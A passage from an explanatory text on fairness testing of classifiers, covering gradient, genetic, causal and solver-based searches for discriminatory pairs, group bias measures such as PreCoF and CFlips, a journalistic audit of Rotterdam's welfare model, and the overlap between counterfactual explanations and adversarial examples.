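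In the local phase, ADF gives working hours a 0.612 probability of being picked, because they affect the output least. Native country gets 0.131, and no other feature gets more than 0.075. ADF picks working hours and lowers the man's from 41 to 40, leaving everything else unchanged. Changing the gender of this new man also flips the label, so ADF counts him as a second discovery.

### What the gradients gained

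Zhang and colleagues compared ADF with Aequitas and SG on six-layer networks trained on three datasets: the census data, marketing records from a Portuguese bank, and German credit records. In the comparison with Aequitas, they gave each tool 1,000 global attempts (600 for the credit data) and another 1,000 local attempts around each discriminatory row it found. In the comparison with SG, they gave each tool 500 seconds. The table gives the number of distinct discriminatory rows.

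| Dataset and attribute | Aequitas | ADF | SG, 500 s | ADF, 500 s |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Census, age | 6,045 | 256,980 | 544 | 3,453 |
| Census, race | 4,737 | 139,179 | 632 | 4,290 |
| Census, gender | 2,930 | 47,644 | 280 | 4,164 |
| Bank, age | 8,949 | 364,758 | 842 | 3,587 |
| Credit, age | 38,479 | 233,664 | 1,574 | 3,923 |
| Credit, gender | 4,996 | 73,497 | 926 | 4,091 |

The design of the first comparison, with Aequitas, magnifies ADF's lead. For gender in the census data, ADF found 334 discriminatory rows in its global phase and Aequitas found 37, and each of those rows led to another 1,000 attempts. ADF therefore tested about eight times as many distinct rows, but its hit rate was only about twice as high (18% against 9%). ADF and SG had almost the same average hit rates (42.8% and 41.5%), so ADF's advantage over SG came from speed.

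The credit results deserve less weight than the others. That network's accuracy was 100%, which suggests that it had memorised its small dataset.

### Fewer gradients, or none

ADF computes two new gradients at every step. Zhang, Zhang and Zhang (2021), in *Efficient white-box fairness testing through gradient search*, reduced this computation with a tool called EIDIG. In the global phase, EIDIG adds half of the accumulated past gradient to each new one. This momentum steadies the search and can move it past points where a single gradient would leave it stuck. In the local phase, a small step hardly changes which features matter, so EIDIG can reuse the same probabilities for choosing features for several steps, typically five. EIDIG found 19% more discriminatory rows than the best earlier method and ran about 2.2 times as fast.

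EIDIG also uses the gradient of the model's output instead of the gradient of the loss, and moves both twins to lower the model's confidence in their current label. This skips some computation and may fix a flaw in ADF, whose loss is based on the true label. If the model already mislabels a seed, raising that loss pushes the row further from the threshold.

NeuronFair (2022) computes gradients only for neurons it has identified as biased. ExpGA (2022) needs no gradients. It uses an explanation method to choose promising seeds, then runs a genetic search around them. Zhao, Toda and Kitamura (2024), in *Approximation-guided Fairness Testing through Discriminatory Space Analysis*, approximated the model with decision trees, as SG does, but drew test rows by sampling paths through the trees. They reported 3.42 times the efficiency of ExpGA and slightly more varied results.

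MAFT keeps EIDIG's procedure but estimates the gradients from the model's outputs:

g_i ≈ (f(x + h·e_i) − f(x)) / h

Here f is the output, and adding h·e_i changes feature i by h and leaves the other features unchanged. This is the same one-feature-at-a-time method that would recover the gradients of the bank's formula, and it requires scores, not just labels. A row with n features requires n + 1 outputs, which MAFT requests as a batch.

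MAFT's results were stable for values of h from about 10⁻⁵ upwards, although the hit rate fell at 10. When h was 10⁻⁶ or smaller, rounding errors swamped the change in output and MAFT did worse than ADF. Wang and colleagues recommend setting h to 1, the smallest possible step between two categories. A rough estimate of the gradient is often good enough because ADF and EIDIG use only the sign of each gradient in the global phase.

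The evaluation of MAFT used six-layer networks trained on seven datasets, with up to 1,000 seeds and 1,000 local attempts per discovery. MAFT found 5.6% more discriminatory rows than EIDIG and was 16% slower, but neither difference was statistically significant. It found nearly 15 times as many rows as Aequitas. So by 2024, an auditor who could see only a network's scores could search about as well as one who had its weights.

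### Looking for new starting points

These tools typically take up to ten steps to find a discriminatory row, then search around it for 1,000 steps. In *Dissecting Global Search*, Quan, Li and colleagues asked whether this is a good use of effort. They gave three tools 100,000 local steps and varied the number of starting rows those steps were divided among. They do not name the dataset. The cells give the total number of discriminatory rows found.

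| Starting rows × steps around each | ADF | EIDIG | NeuronFair |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 × 1,000 | 17,694 | 15,438 | 13,232 |
| 200 × 500 | 21,623 | 19,332 | 16,223 |
| 400 × 250 | 25,341 | 23,058 | 19,296 |
| 500 × 200 | 27,525 | 24,834 | 20,984 |

All three tools found over 50% more pairs with 500 starting rows than with 100, probably because a long search around one row keeps revisiting the same neighbours. The budget excludes the work of finding the starting rows, which Quan and colleagues consider small because the global phase takes so few steps.

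They therefore built GRFT (2025), which puts its effort into the global phase. Like CERTIFAI in the previous section, it uses a genetic search, but it breeds rows for a different quality:

fitness(x) = Σ_k ‖f(x) − f(x_k)‖₁

The rows x_k are copies of x with other protected values, f gives the model's output probabilities, and ‖·‖₁ sums the absolute differences. A row has high fitness if changing its protected attribute shifts the output probabilities a lot, whether or not the label flips.

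GRFT makes 100 variants of a seed by shifting unprotected features by up to five units, then checks each variant for a label flip. If none flips, it picks pairs of parents from the fittest tenth, swaps some of their values, changes three unprotected features in some of the offspring, and clips the results. It repeats this for up to ten generations and stops at the first one that contains a discriminatory row. It keeps every such row in that generation, so one seed can yield many, whereas ADF gets at most one from each seed. The local phase is a random walk that changes one unprotected feature by one unit at each step and keeps the change if the row is still discriminatory.

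This fitness function would be useless on the bank's raw scores, because the six-point penalty for women makes every row equally fit. Networks usually convert scores to probabilities with an S-shaped curve, which is steepest at the threshold. The same penalty then changes the probability most for applicants near the threshold, so the fitness function guides the search toward them.

Quan and colleagues ran GRFT and five other tools on 261 networks: five ordinary ones, 64 altered by developers' methods for reducing discrimination, and 192 quantized versions, which store numbers less precisely to run on small devices. The networks covered five datasets: census, bank, credit, Compas and a law school dataset. Each search started from 1,000 seeds, with up to ten global steps and 1,000 local ones.

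On the ordinary networks, GRFT found an average of 358,843 discriminatory rows in 68 seconds, while EIDIG found 145,420 in just over three hours. LIMI, which uses a generative model to make its rows more natural, found 11,849 in 26 minutes. GRFT is faster partly because it processes all the seeds in batches, so the differences in time are not due to the search strategies alone.

Quan and colleagues state that GRFT performed best on every dataset and every combination of attributes, but their results include two exceptions among the ordinary networks. GRFT found 138,389 rows to EIDIG's 257,761 for age in the bank data, and 285,600 to EIDIG's 324,551 for age and race together in the census data.

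A smaller test on the census data, with 100 local steps per row, separates the contributions of the two phases. GRFT found 13,079 rows in 1.8 seconds. Replacing its random walk with EIDIG's gradient-guided local phase increased the total to 23,039 but took almost 12 minutes. EIDIG's global phase with GRFT's random walk found only 2,340 in 22 seconds. So gradients find more pairs per local step, but the genetic global phase accounts for most of GRFT's advantage, and an auditor with limited time does better with random steps.

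The choice of tool mattered most on networks that someone had already tried to fix. One simple repair adds a copy of each training row with the protected attribute changed and the outcome left the same. On networks retrained this way, EIDIG found an average of 840 discriminatory rows in 45 minutes, and GRFT found 7,217 in 50 seconds, so an audit using EIDIG would have made the networks look much fairer.

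Quantization also changed the results. With gender as the protected attribute in the credit data, GRFT found 18,048 rows in a repaired network and 56,599 after the lightest level of quantization. The effect was smaller and less consistent on the census data. An auditor should therefore test the version that will be deployed.

Quan and colleagues also tried GRFT on a network that detects smiles in photographs of celebrities. To simulate a change of gender, they added faint noise to a photograph until a second classifier's prediction of the person's gender changed. GRFT found 543 such pairs in 48 minutes. But noise that changes a gender classifier's prediction may not change how the person looks, so these pairs are weak evidence that the smile detector relies on gender.

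### Causal links as a guide

All of these tools treat the protected attribute separately from the other features. Du and Chen noticed that protected attributes often affect the output jointly with one other feature. In the census data, for example, the effect of age on the prediction depends heavily on marital status and much less on education. Their framework, CausalFT, finds that other feature and uses it to guide an existing tool such as ADF.

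CausalFT first learns a causal graph from the training data, a diagram of which features influence which others. It lists the features that the protected attribute influences directly and that in turn influence the outcome. It scores each one by

c(s, j) = (θ / n²) · Σ_α Σ_β |p(y | do(s = α)) − p(y | do(j = β))|

Here s is the protected attribute and j is the candidate partner. The notation do(s = α) means setting s to α and working out what follows from the graph. The sums run over the values of both features, n² normalises them, and θ is the strength of the link between the features. CausalFT picks the feature with the highest median score over 20 random samples. For race in the law school data, it picked the entrance exam score, which had a median of 4.75, compared with 2.29 for the next feature.

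During the search, CausalFT lets the two rows in a pair differ in both the protected attribute and its partner, and changes only the remaining features. At the end, it returns to the strict definition by trying to match each generated row with a real row from the test data that differs only in the protected attribute and gets a different label. It discards invalid rows that have no match. Both rows in a final pair therefore have the same exam score, and their different labels show direct reliance on the protected attribute, as in ADF's pairs.

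Du and Chen tested CausalFT with six tools, four models and 18 combinations of dataset and protected attribute, allowing 10,000 generated rows each time. The models were a logistic regression, a random forest and two neural networks. Across three measures, CausalFT improved results in 1,209 of 1,296 comparisons. It added at most about 270 seconds. Choosing the partner by correlation instead did worse in 64% of comparisons and about as well in 34%.

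CausalFT's gains were often modest. For gender in the census data, with a five-layer network, it raised ADF's hit rate from 27.2% to 28.4% and NeuronFair's from 32.5% to 36.1%, but lowered EIDIG's from 30.8% to 30.1%. Only one of the three measures counts discriminatory pairs. The other two, which account for two thirds of the 1,296 comparisons, measure gaps between groups among the generated rows.

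Du and Chen report that the matching step rarely fails to find a match, which is also puzzling. The census data has about 45,000 rows, while 4.8 billion are possible, so few generated rows should agree with a real one on every unprotected feature.

The graph is best understood as a search aid. In the census graph, age influences gender through marital status, even though getting married does not change anyone's gender. Such a graph can still help an auditor find features that interact in the model, but the auditor should not use it to work out how Maria's career would have gone if she had been a man.

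### Proving that no pair exists

A search that finds no discriminatory pair may have missed one. A solver, a program that either finds values meeting a set of conditions or proves that there are none, can in principle determine whether such a pair exists. For this purpose, *Concolic Testing on Individual Fairness of Neural Network Models* (Huang, Hong and Yu, 2025) joins two copies of a network into one. Both copies receive the same unprotected features, but their protected values can differ. The combined network outputs 1 if the two labels differ and 0 if they agree, so a discriminatory pair exists exactly when some valid input makes it output 1.

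Their tool, PyFair, explores this network by concolic ("concrete" and "symbolic") testing. It runs an input through the network and records the condition at every branch. The branches come from the network's units, most of which pass on a positive number unchanged and turn a negative one into zero. In their worked example, a small network has a protected input x and an unprotected input y, and one unit computes x − y. The starting input, x = 0 and y = 5, gives −5, so PyFair records that x − y is not positive. It then uses the solver to look for an input that makes x − y positive, runs that input, and records the new conditions. On the seventh round, it finds that (1, 2) and (0, 2) get different labels.

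If PyFair explores every branch and finds no pair, then none exists. According to Huang and colleagues, this holds only if the solver's version of the network matches the network's decision rule exactly and includes the allowed range of every feature. If a run stops early without finding a pair, one may still exist.

A simpler version of the new tool, which starts from real rows and changes only the protected values, found pairs in 23 of 25 small networks from the census, bank and credit datasets. Fairify, an earlier solver-based tool, found pairs in 19 within its limit of 30 minutes per network. The time budgets were unequal, since the new tool ran for ten hours on one of the bank networks. Fairify also found a pair in a credit network where the new tool had tested 1,500 rows without finding one.

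The same experiment showed that random testing can miss such pairs. Huang and colleagues took 100 random rows from the data, changed the protected value, and repeated this 100 times. No label flipped in four of the bank networks, yet the solver found pairs in all four. They also examined a census network before and after other researchers had retrained it on pairs from ADF or EIDIG. Retraining cut the share of flips in random samples from 9.3% to between 1.0% and 2.6%. PyFair still found a pair in each retrained network, after searches of four to seven hours.

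Proofs that no such pairs exist remain rare. To test PyFair's ability to produce them, Huang and colleagues set every connection from the age input to zero in five credit networks, so that age could not affect the label. PyFair proved that two of the networks had no pairs, one in 40 seconds and the other two seconds before the 30-minute limit. It ran out of time on the other three, although anyone with access to the weights could have seen at once that they had none. The number of possible branch combinations can double with every unit, so a network with 100 units can have up to 2¹⁰⁰ of them.

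### How many ways one person can be treated

*Uncovering Discrimination Clusters* (Akash, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) replaces this kind of solver with mixed-integer programming, the technique Russell used for minimal edits. Its tool, HyFair, also makes two copies of the network, but it looks for the pair of rows with the largest gap in score. If the largest possible gap is at most 0.05, HyFair certifies the network as fair. This differs from looking for label flips, because scores of 0.70 and 0.80 count as a violation even if both lead to approval, while scores of 0.49 and 0.51 do not, even if only one leads to approval.

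HyFair found more violations than Fairify on 17 of 20 census and bank networks. The 20 networks had between 10 and 318 neurons, and the solver timeout was 100 seconds. On the first census network, HyFair found 23 violations on average, the first after half a second, while Fairify averaged 1.4 and needed 82 seconds to find one.

Akash and colleagues describe the bank networks BM4 and BM7 as certified because HyFair found no violation in either. But Fairify found violations in both in the same comparison, averaging 8.4 in BM7. The researchers suggest that the two kinds of solver explore different regions of the input space. That could explain why a search missed violations, but a proof has to cover every region. Perhaps HyFair ran out of time, or the two tools allowed different ranges of values. Until someone settles this, these two certificates should not count as evidence that the networks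 are fair.

HyFair also measures severity. Tools like GRFT return hundreds of thousands of pairs without indicating which are worst. HyFair takes one person, generates copies with every combination of protected values, and counts how many clearly different scores the network gives them. With a tolerance of 0.05, scores between 0 and 1 fall into at most 20 bands. If a person's copies fall into two bands, they may all get the same label, but if they fall into 19, the scores cover nearly the whole range and the label depends on the protected values.

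Proving that no person's copies fall into more than k bands would require k + 1 copies of the network, which soon becomes too slow as k grows. HyFair uses the solver only to find a first violation, then searches around it with simulated annealing, a random search that sometimes accepts a worse candidate to avoid getting stuck. In four hours on the second census network, it found an average of 2,245 discriminatory rows, of which only about four reached the maximum of 19 bands.

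HyFair describes where such extreme cases occur by sampling rows around them and fitting a decision tree that separates the top 5% from the rest. For the same network, one branch covers unmarried people who work at most 64 hours a week, have capital gains of at most $11,000, and come from one of six countries, with further conditions on their type of employer. An auditor can then count how many people in the real data fit a description like this.

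## Reading a minimal edit as evidence of reliance

Under Wachter and colleagues' rule, an edit that changes race shows that the classifier depends on race, while an edit that leaves race unchanged doesn't show whether it does. They don't derive the rule, but a short argument supports it and also provides a test for edits that may not be the smallest.

### Restoring the attribute

Let (a, u) be a person's row, where a is the protected attribute and u is everything else, and suppose the smallest label-changing edit is (a′, u′), with a′ different from a. Restoring the original attribute while keeping the rest of the edit gives (a, u′). This row is closer to the original than (a′, u′) is, provided that changing a adds to the distance. If it also changed the label, it would be a smaller label-changing edit than the smallest one, which is impossible, so it must have the old label. The rows (a,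 u′) and (a′, u′) therefore form a discriminatory pair.

If the smallest edit that changes the label leaves the protected attribute alone, the classifier may still rely on that attribute, because other edits can also change the label.

The argument assumes that the search found the smallest edit, which gradient and genetic searches cannot guarantee. For example, Nadia earns £36,000 and has five years in her job. Under the bank's original formula she scores 36 + 10 − 6 = 40, ten points short of approval. Suppose a genetic search changes her sex to male and her income to £46,000, and the bank approves the edited application. If we change the sex back to female and leave the income at £46,000, the score is 50 and the bank still approves. The change of sex didn't affect the decision, so this edit is not evidence that the formula relies on sex.

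Suppose instead that the search returns a man who earns £40,000 and scores 50. A woman with that income scores 44, and the bank refuses her. The auditor has a discriminatory pair, regardless of how the search found the edit or whether a smaller one exists. The restoration check takes one extra query and needs only the label. If the label does not change back, the auditor should drop the attribute change from the edit but should not conclude that the classifier ignores sex, since the bank's formula penalises women in both versions of the example.

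Two more queries, on Nadia's own record, show where the dependence holds.

| | Income £36,000 (Nadia's own) | Income £40,000 (edited) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Woman | 40, refuse | 44, refuse |
| Man | 46, refuse | 50, approve |

The right-hand column proves that the label depends on sex for an applicant with £40,000 and five years in the job. The left-hand column shows that Nadia's refusal does not depend on her sex, because the bank would also have refused a man with her record. Wachter and colleagues write that an individual's treatment depends on race in such cases. The same claim about sex is true of Nadia only in the looser sense that she needs £10,000 more to get the loan, while a man with her record needs £4,000 more. The edit must change only the protected attribute for the check to establish that the original person's label depends on it, as when changing Maria's sex alone got her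 the loan.

The same check works for proxies but proves less. If restoring an employment gap brings back the refusal, the label depends on the gap, but linking the gap to sex requires outside data.

### Which features flip the label for each group

One pair says little about how a classifier treats women or men in general. Goethals, Martens and Calders (2023), in *PreCoF*, turned individual edits into measures that compare groups. Their measure of explicit bias counts the people with an unfavourable prediction who would get a favourable one if only their protected attribute changed. As a share of group g, it is

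explicit(g) = (members of g whose label flips) / (members of g with an unfavourable label)

Each flip shows that the model relies directly on the protected attribute for that person. Goethals and colleagues trained random forests, which combine many decision trees, on five datasets and tested them on people not in the training data. In the dataset of juvenile offenders in Catalonia, 7 of 28 foreigners (25%) would have received a favourable prediction if recorded as locals, and no local would have gained from being recorded as a foreigner. In a law school dataset, 45 non-white students would have gained from being recorded as white, and 3 white students from being recorded as non-white.

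In Adult, a census income dataset, changing the sex field would have given 13 women and one man a high-income prediction. Thirteen is a small number, since women make up about a third of Adult's 48,842 rows and even a test set of a tenth of the data would include about 1,600 of them. Yet the model predicted a high income for 24.2% of men and only 7.3% of women, and the gap was just as wide after Goethals and colleagues retrained it without the sex field. Most of the gap can therefore arise without direct reliance on sex.

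To find the features behind such gaps, they use a measure of implicit bias. They remove the protected attribute, retrain the model, and take everyone with an unfavourable prediction. For each person and each feature j, they try a set of common values and record whether changing j alone flips the label. Then

CoF(j, g) = (members of g whose label flips when j alone changes) / (members of g with an unfavourable label)

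PreCoF(j) = CoF(j, protected group) − CoF(j, other group)

They illustrate this with ten pupils, five girls and five boys. A model predicts that a pupil will fail if they attend School 2 or have a low IQ. It predicts that four girls will fail, all of whom attend School 2 and have a high IQ. Changing the school would change the prediction for all four, so CoF(school, girls) = 4/4. It also predicts that three boys will fail. To get a passing prediction, one needs a different school, one needs a higher IQ, and one needs both, so CoF(school, boys) = 1/3. PreCoF is 1 − 1/3 = 2/3 for school and 0 − 1/3 = −1/3 for IQ. Hobby is the feature most closely correlated with sex, but its PreCoF is 0 because the model doesn't use it.

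The two kinds of bias can favour different groups. In real data on student performance, the model would have predicted above-average results for three more boys had they been girls, and no girl would have received a better prediction as a boy. But girls more often attended the school with the lower average grade, and the model penalised that school. Girls scored higher than boys on average (12.25 against 11.41), yet the model predicted success for fewer of them. Removing the sex field widened the gap in predictions from 4.3 to 11.5 percentage points, because the model had been using the field in the girls' favour.

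PreCoF avoids some problems of a minimal-edit search. It tries every feature, so it has no distance function to tune and cannot stop at a smaller edit. Goethals and colleagues also tested NICE, the search that copies values from a similar real row, in its place. They found broadly the same patterns but missed some explicit bias. They also allow implausible edits. If all the men in a hiring dataset were tall and all the women short, a method restricted to plausible rows could not show that women were being rejected because of their height.

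The measure can miss bias because it changes only one feature at a time. In Compas, the criminal justice dataset, every feature appeared more often in the edits of people who were not African-American. Their scores were closer to the threshold, so a single change was more often enough to flip the decision. A group whose scores are far from the threshold will have few one-feature edits, however biased the model is against it. The measure can also miss a penalty that applies only to a combination of protected attributes, such as being a Black woman, so Goethals and colleagues recommend testing combinations as well.

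Removing the attribute and retraining also produces a different model. The implicit-bias figures describe that retrained model, so they apply to a lender's deployed classifier only if it already leaves out sex.

### How far each group has to move

The burden measure that Sharma and colleagues built into their genetic search, CERTIFAI, looks at the size of the edits:

burden(g) = average of d(x, c*) over the members x of g with an unfavourable label

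Here c* is the closest row found with a favourable label. On Adult, burden was higher for Black people and for the category "Other" than for the remaining races. Sharma and colleagues report that their model was 99.2% accurate on test data, whereas the best of ten models in a later study of the same dataset reached 87%. Information about the outcome may have leaked into their features, so the burden result deserves some caution.

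A difference in burden is not enough to identify its cause. Suppose the bank refuses Nadia and another woman, who score 40 and 36, and two men with the same records, who score 46 and 42. Count £10,000 of income as one unit of distance and allow only income to change. The women's distances are 1.0 and 1.4, so their burden is 1.2. The men's are 0.4 and 0.8, so theirs is 0.6. The difference is due entirely to the six-point penalty. If the bank instead had no penalty, but each woman earned £6,000 less than an otherwise identical man, the scores and burdens would be the same.

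Averaging only over refused people can also hide part of the harm. If Maria, at a distance of 0.4, joins the two women in the first case, the women's average falls from 1.2 to 0.93. The men's average stays at 0.6 because the bank approves a man with her record. The narrower gap makes the bank look fairer, even though Maria is the applicant whom the penalty most clearly harmed.

### Whether the edited person resembles the other group

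An edit can turn a woman's record into one typical of a man without touching any sex field. Cornacchia, Anelli and colleagues (2023), in *Counterfactual Reasoning for Bias Evaluation and Detection in a Fairness under Unawareness*, proposed a way to detect this. They train the decision model without protected attributes and generate k altered rows that would get each refused person a favourable label. A separate classifier, trained to predict the person's group from the remaining features, then labels the original row and the altered ones. The measure, called counterfactual flips or CFlips, is

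CFlips(x) = (1/k) · Σ 1[s(cᵢ) ≠ s(x)]

where s is the group classifier, cᵢ is the i-th altered row, and the bracket counts 1 if the predicted group has changed and 0 if not. In their example, a bank refuses two women and the method makes two altered rows for each. Both of one woman's rows look male, so her CFlips is 2/2 = 1. Neither of the other's does, so hers is 0. The average for the women is 0.5. What matters is the difference between this figure and the men's.

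Cornacchia and colleagues tested seven ordinary models and three trained to reduce discrimination. They used DiCE to produce 100 counterfactual rows for each refused person, once with a genetic search and once by picking real rows from the data. The table shows the difference between women and men, in percentage points, for four of the models. The last two columns use a version of Adult that omits both the protected attributes and the features most correlated with them.

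| Decision model | Adult, genetic | Adult, real rows | Reduced Adult, genetic | Reduced Adult, real rows |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Logistic regression | 67.1 | 76.0 | 40.0 | 8.4 |
| XGBoost (boosted decision trees) | 70.4 | 78.4 | 69.0 | 59.2 |
| Neural network | 71.3 | 78.0 | 92.4 | 89.4 |
| Adversarial debiasing | 8.0 | 53.9 | 33.2 | 85.8 |

Both the method used to make the altered rows and the number of rows can change the result. Adversarial debiasing trains a model so that a second network cannot guess people's group from its output. On Adult, it looks almost even-handed with the genetic search but far from even-handed with real rows. A companion paper, *Counterfactual Fair Opportunity* (Cornacchia, Anelli and colleagues, 2023), found that the difference for another debiased model on Adult was 0.3 points with ten altered rows per person and 32.5 with a hundred. One likely reason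 is that additional rows lie further from the original.

The group classifier also has to be accurate. On German credit data, the classifier used for the main results was right 69% of the time. Since 69% of the people in that dataset are men, always answering "man" would have done equally well.

A bigger difficulty is that a large difference may reflect the data rather than how the model uses them. According to the companion paper, XGBoost's CFlips on Adult was 79.5% for women and 9.1% for men. By the dataset's published proportions, about 31% of the men and 11% of the women earn more than $50,000, and roughly 85% of the high earners are men. If a generator ignored the applicant and returned a random high earner, and the group classifier were always right, CFlips would be 85% for women and 15% for men. That 70-point difference is almost exactly the same as XGBoost's. The measure shows that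 people who get favourable predictions tend to have records typical of men. It cannot establish reliance on sex through proxies unless the difference clearly exceeds this kind of benchmark.

CFlips also does not account for the size of the edit, as Cornacchia and colleagues acknowledge. Their companion measure ranks the altered rows from closest to furthest and weights the row at rank p by 1 / log₂(p + 1), so a change of group counts more in a closer row. The score is the share of the total weight that belongs to rows that did not change group, so 1 means that no row changed. With two rows, the weights are 1 and 0.63, and the score is 0.63 / 1.63 = 0.39 if only the closer row changes group and 1 / 1.63 = 0.61 if only the further one does. On Adult, XGBoost scored about 0.90 for men and 0.23 for women, so giving more weight to close edits barely narrowed the difference.

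### Same decision, different reasons

Two people can get the same label because of different features. Popoola and Sheppard (2025), in *Do Fair Models Reason Fairly?*, tried to measure this in credit decisions. They pair each applicant with a real person from the other group who had the same true outcome and the most similar finances. They then calculate how much each feature contributed to each person's score, relative to the same baseline row, and scale each list of contributions to length 1. The inconsistency score is half the distance between the two lists:

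½ · ‖g − g̃‖

The score ranges from 0, when the contributions are in the same proportions, to 1, when they are exactly opposite. If income and credit history contribute 3 and 4 points for one applicant and 4 and 3 for the other, the scaled lists are (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.6), and the score is 0.14.

They compared an ordinary neural network, five established methods of reducing discrimination, and a network trained to keep the inconsistency score low. The datasets were German credit, Adult, US mortgage records from 2024 and a synthetic dataset. The table gives the average score and, in brackets, the share of people who got the same label as their match but for different reasons.

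| Method | German credit | Adult |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No fairness constraint | 0.56 (68%) | 0.48 (68%) |
| Thresholds adjusted after training | 0.55 (92%) | 0.60 (92%) |
| Error rates constrained during training | 0.54 (90%) | 0.60 (93%) |
| Trained for consistent explanations | 0.21 (17%) | 0.08 (1%) |

On the mortgage data, the existing methods scored between about 0.36 and 0.40, and the new one scored 0.26. Popoola and Sheppard conclude that methods that equalise outcomes leave a "hidden procedural bias" in place.

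The inconsistency scores are weaker evidence of bias than they seem, because the matched people differ in more than their group. For example, if the bank's formula has no penalty for sex and the baseline applicant earns £40,000 and has five years in the job, a man with £44,000 and five years gets four points more than the baseline, all from income. A woman with £41,000 and six years gets one extra point from income and two from job years. The bank approves both, with scores of 54 and 53. The contributions of income and job years, (4, 0) for the man and (1, 2) for the woman, give an inconsistency score of 0.53, close to the averages for German credit, although the formula treats women and men identically.

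Popoola and Sheppard accept that a model that treats groups identically can score above zero, and argue that closer matches limit the effect. But scaling every list to length 1 magnifies small differences for applicants near the baseline. A useful control would match each applicant with a similar person of the same sex and measure how much higher the score is for pairs of different sexes. In a later survey, *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, Popoola and Sheppard (2026) argue that explanations computed after training can never certify that a model reasons fairly.

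### From one pair to the number of people affected

A discriminatory pair proves that the classifier treats at least one possible applicant differently because of a protected attribute, but even thousands of pairs don't show how many real applicants it treats that way. ADF, the gradient-guided tool from the previous section, makes most of its pairs by repeatedly adjusting rows that it has already moved towards the threshold. The number of pairs therefore depends on how long the search ran, and many of the rows may not match any real person.

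Conversely, a solver found pairs that random checks had missed in the four bank networks. These networks do rely on the protected attribute for some inputs, but perhaps for hardly any customers.

To estimate prevalence, an auditor should draw a random sample from the people the classifier actually decides on, change only the protected attribute in each row, and count the flips. If 30 of 1,000 applicants flip, the estimate is 3%, with a 95% margin of error of

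1.96 · √(0.03 · 0.97 / 1,000) ≈ 0.011

or about one percentage point either way. If none flip, the auditor can be 95% confident that the true share is below about 0.3%, but cannot conclude that it is zero. The same arithmetic shows how little 28 people can establish. The 25% share for foreigners in Catalonia is compatible with a true figure anywhere from about 13% to 43%.

The auditor can use fewer queries by sampling more heavily near the threshold, as long as the estimate weights each group by its share of applicants. Suppose 10% of applicants score within ten points of the threshold. The auditor tests 200 of these applicants and 200 of the others, and finds 40 flips in the first group and none in the second. The raw share is 40 out of 400, or 10%, but the estimate for all applicants is 0.1 × 20% + 0.9 × 0% = 2%.

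The auditor should also report which way the labels flip. If changing the recorded sex from female to male would help as many women as it would hurt, the classifier relies on sex but favours neither group overall. All these figures measure only direct reliance, so they would miss indirect reliance, such as a penalty for employment gaps. Wachter and colleagues expect large-scale statistical analysis to work better for systematic bias of that kind than explanations of individual decisions.

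### An audit of Rotterdam's welfare model

Journalists have carried out one of the most thorough audits of a deployed scoring system. From 2017, the city of Rotterdam used a model built with the consulting firm Accenture to choose which of its roughly 30,000 welfare recipients to investigate for fraud. According to Lighthouse Reports (2023), an investigative newsroom working with WIRED, the model took 315 inputs, including age, gender and language skills. The city investigated the recipients with the highest scores. Officials sometimes visited homes, where they reportedly counted toothbrushes. Small errors led to benefit cuts or large repayment demands.

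According to the Pulitzer Center, Accenture had promised "unbiased citizen outcomes", and a city alderman said there was "no bias in both the input and output". The city later told Lighthouse Reports that it had never run code to test whether the model disproportionately flagged vulnerable groups.

The reporters used freedom-of-information laws to obtain the code, the training data and the model itself, a set of boosted decision trees. They reconstructed the system, experimented on it, and concluded that it discriminated by gender and ethnicity. Gender was an input that affected the score, so the model relied on it directly. For ethnicity, the project page *rotterdam risk scores* points to language skill, which also affected the score and can act as a proxy.

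Because Rotterdam investigated the highest scorers, a recipient's label depended on other people's scores as well as their own. Changing someone's gender could raise their score, but not enough for the city to investigate them. An audit of a ranking system therefore needs the scores and the cut-off to establish how many people were affected.

### Why dependence does not settle the legal question

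Wachter and colleagues caution that showing a protected attribute influenced a decision does not by itself prove illegal discrimination, because the law may allow a justification. When a decision relies on a proxy, the main issue is often whether using that proxy is justified. Goethals and colleagues explain that a neutral criterion that disadvantages a protected group can still be lawful if it is necessary and proportionate. In their example, an employer might defend height as a criterion for hiring firefighters but hardly for hiring a chief executive, where it would mostly be a proxy for gender.

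A classifier that passes the restoration check may still be unlawful. Goethals and colleagues note that discrimination law in several countries does not require proof that the protected attribute caused the decision, so a claimant may succeed by showing that a neutral rule puts their group at a substantial disadvantage.

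## When the smallest change is an accident of the model or the search

The restoration check shows that a label depends on a protected attribute at one row. The classifier may have learned that dependence from its data, or it may behave erratically around that row. The search may also have stopped there by chance. Both problems also arise in work on adversarial examples, because attackers search for adversarial examples in almost the same way.

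### One search under two names

Wachter's objective weighs the distance from the original row against the distance from a target score. An attacker looking for a small change that fools a model weighs the same two quantities. Wachter and colleagues described an adversarial example as "a counterfactual by a different name", but Freiesleben (2020) disputes this in *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples*.

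Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples*, worked out how far apart the results of the two searches can be. They start with a linear score, in which each feature has a fixed weight. Let w be the list of weights, ‖w‖² the sum of their squares, and m the gap between the current score and the target. With a squared distance, Wachter's search changes the row by

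δ = m · w / (‖w‖² + λ)

where λ now multiplies the distance, not the miss. An attack called DeepFool changes it by

δ = m · w / ‖w‖²

As λ shrinks towards zero, the two changes become identical.

Maria scores 46 and needs 50, so m is 4. The weights in the bank's original formula are 1 for each £1,000 of income, 2 for each year in the job and −6 for being a woman, so ‖w‖² is 41. DeepFool would add £98 to her income and ten weeks to her time in the job, and would lower the value in the sex field from 1 to 0.41. Wachter's search with a tiny λ would do the same. Pawelczyk and colleagues name a positive λ at which the two methods should match exactly, ‖w‖² / (‖w‖² − 1), but putting it into their formula leaves Maria at 49.9, just short of approval.

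For other values of λ, they prove upper bounds on the distance between the two results. The bounds are tighter for rows near the threshold and for models with small gradients. They also compare two methods that search the latent codes of a generative model, the lists of numbers from which it produces rows. One is an explanation method, C-CHVAE, and the other is an attack, NAE. If both use the same generative model, their objectives differ only because C-CHVAE holds the protected features fixed. An auditor who frees those features is therefore solving the attacker's problem. The two resulting rows can be no further apart than

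L · (r₁ + r₂)

where r₁ and r₂ are the distances the searches moved from the original latent code, and L is the most that a row can change per unit of movement in the code.

All results on the Adult, Compas and German credit data stayed within these bounds. Pawelczyk and colleagues also ranked the features by how much each method changed them and measured the correlation between the rankings. A correlation of 1 means the order is the same, and 0 means the rankings are unrelated. The table gives the average correlations for neural networks.

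| Attack | Wachter's search, Compas | Wachter's search, Adult | C-CHVAE, Compas | C-CHVAE, Adult |
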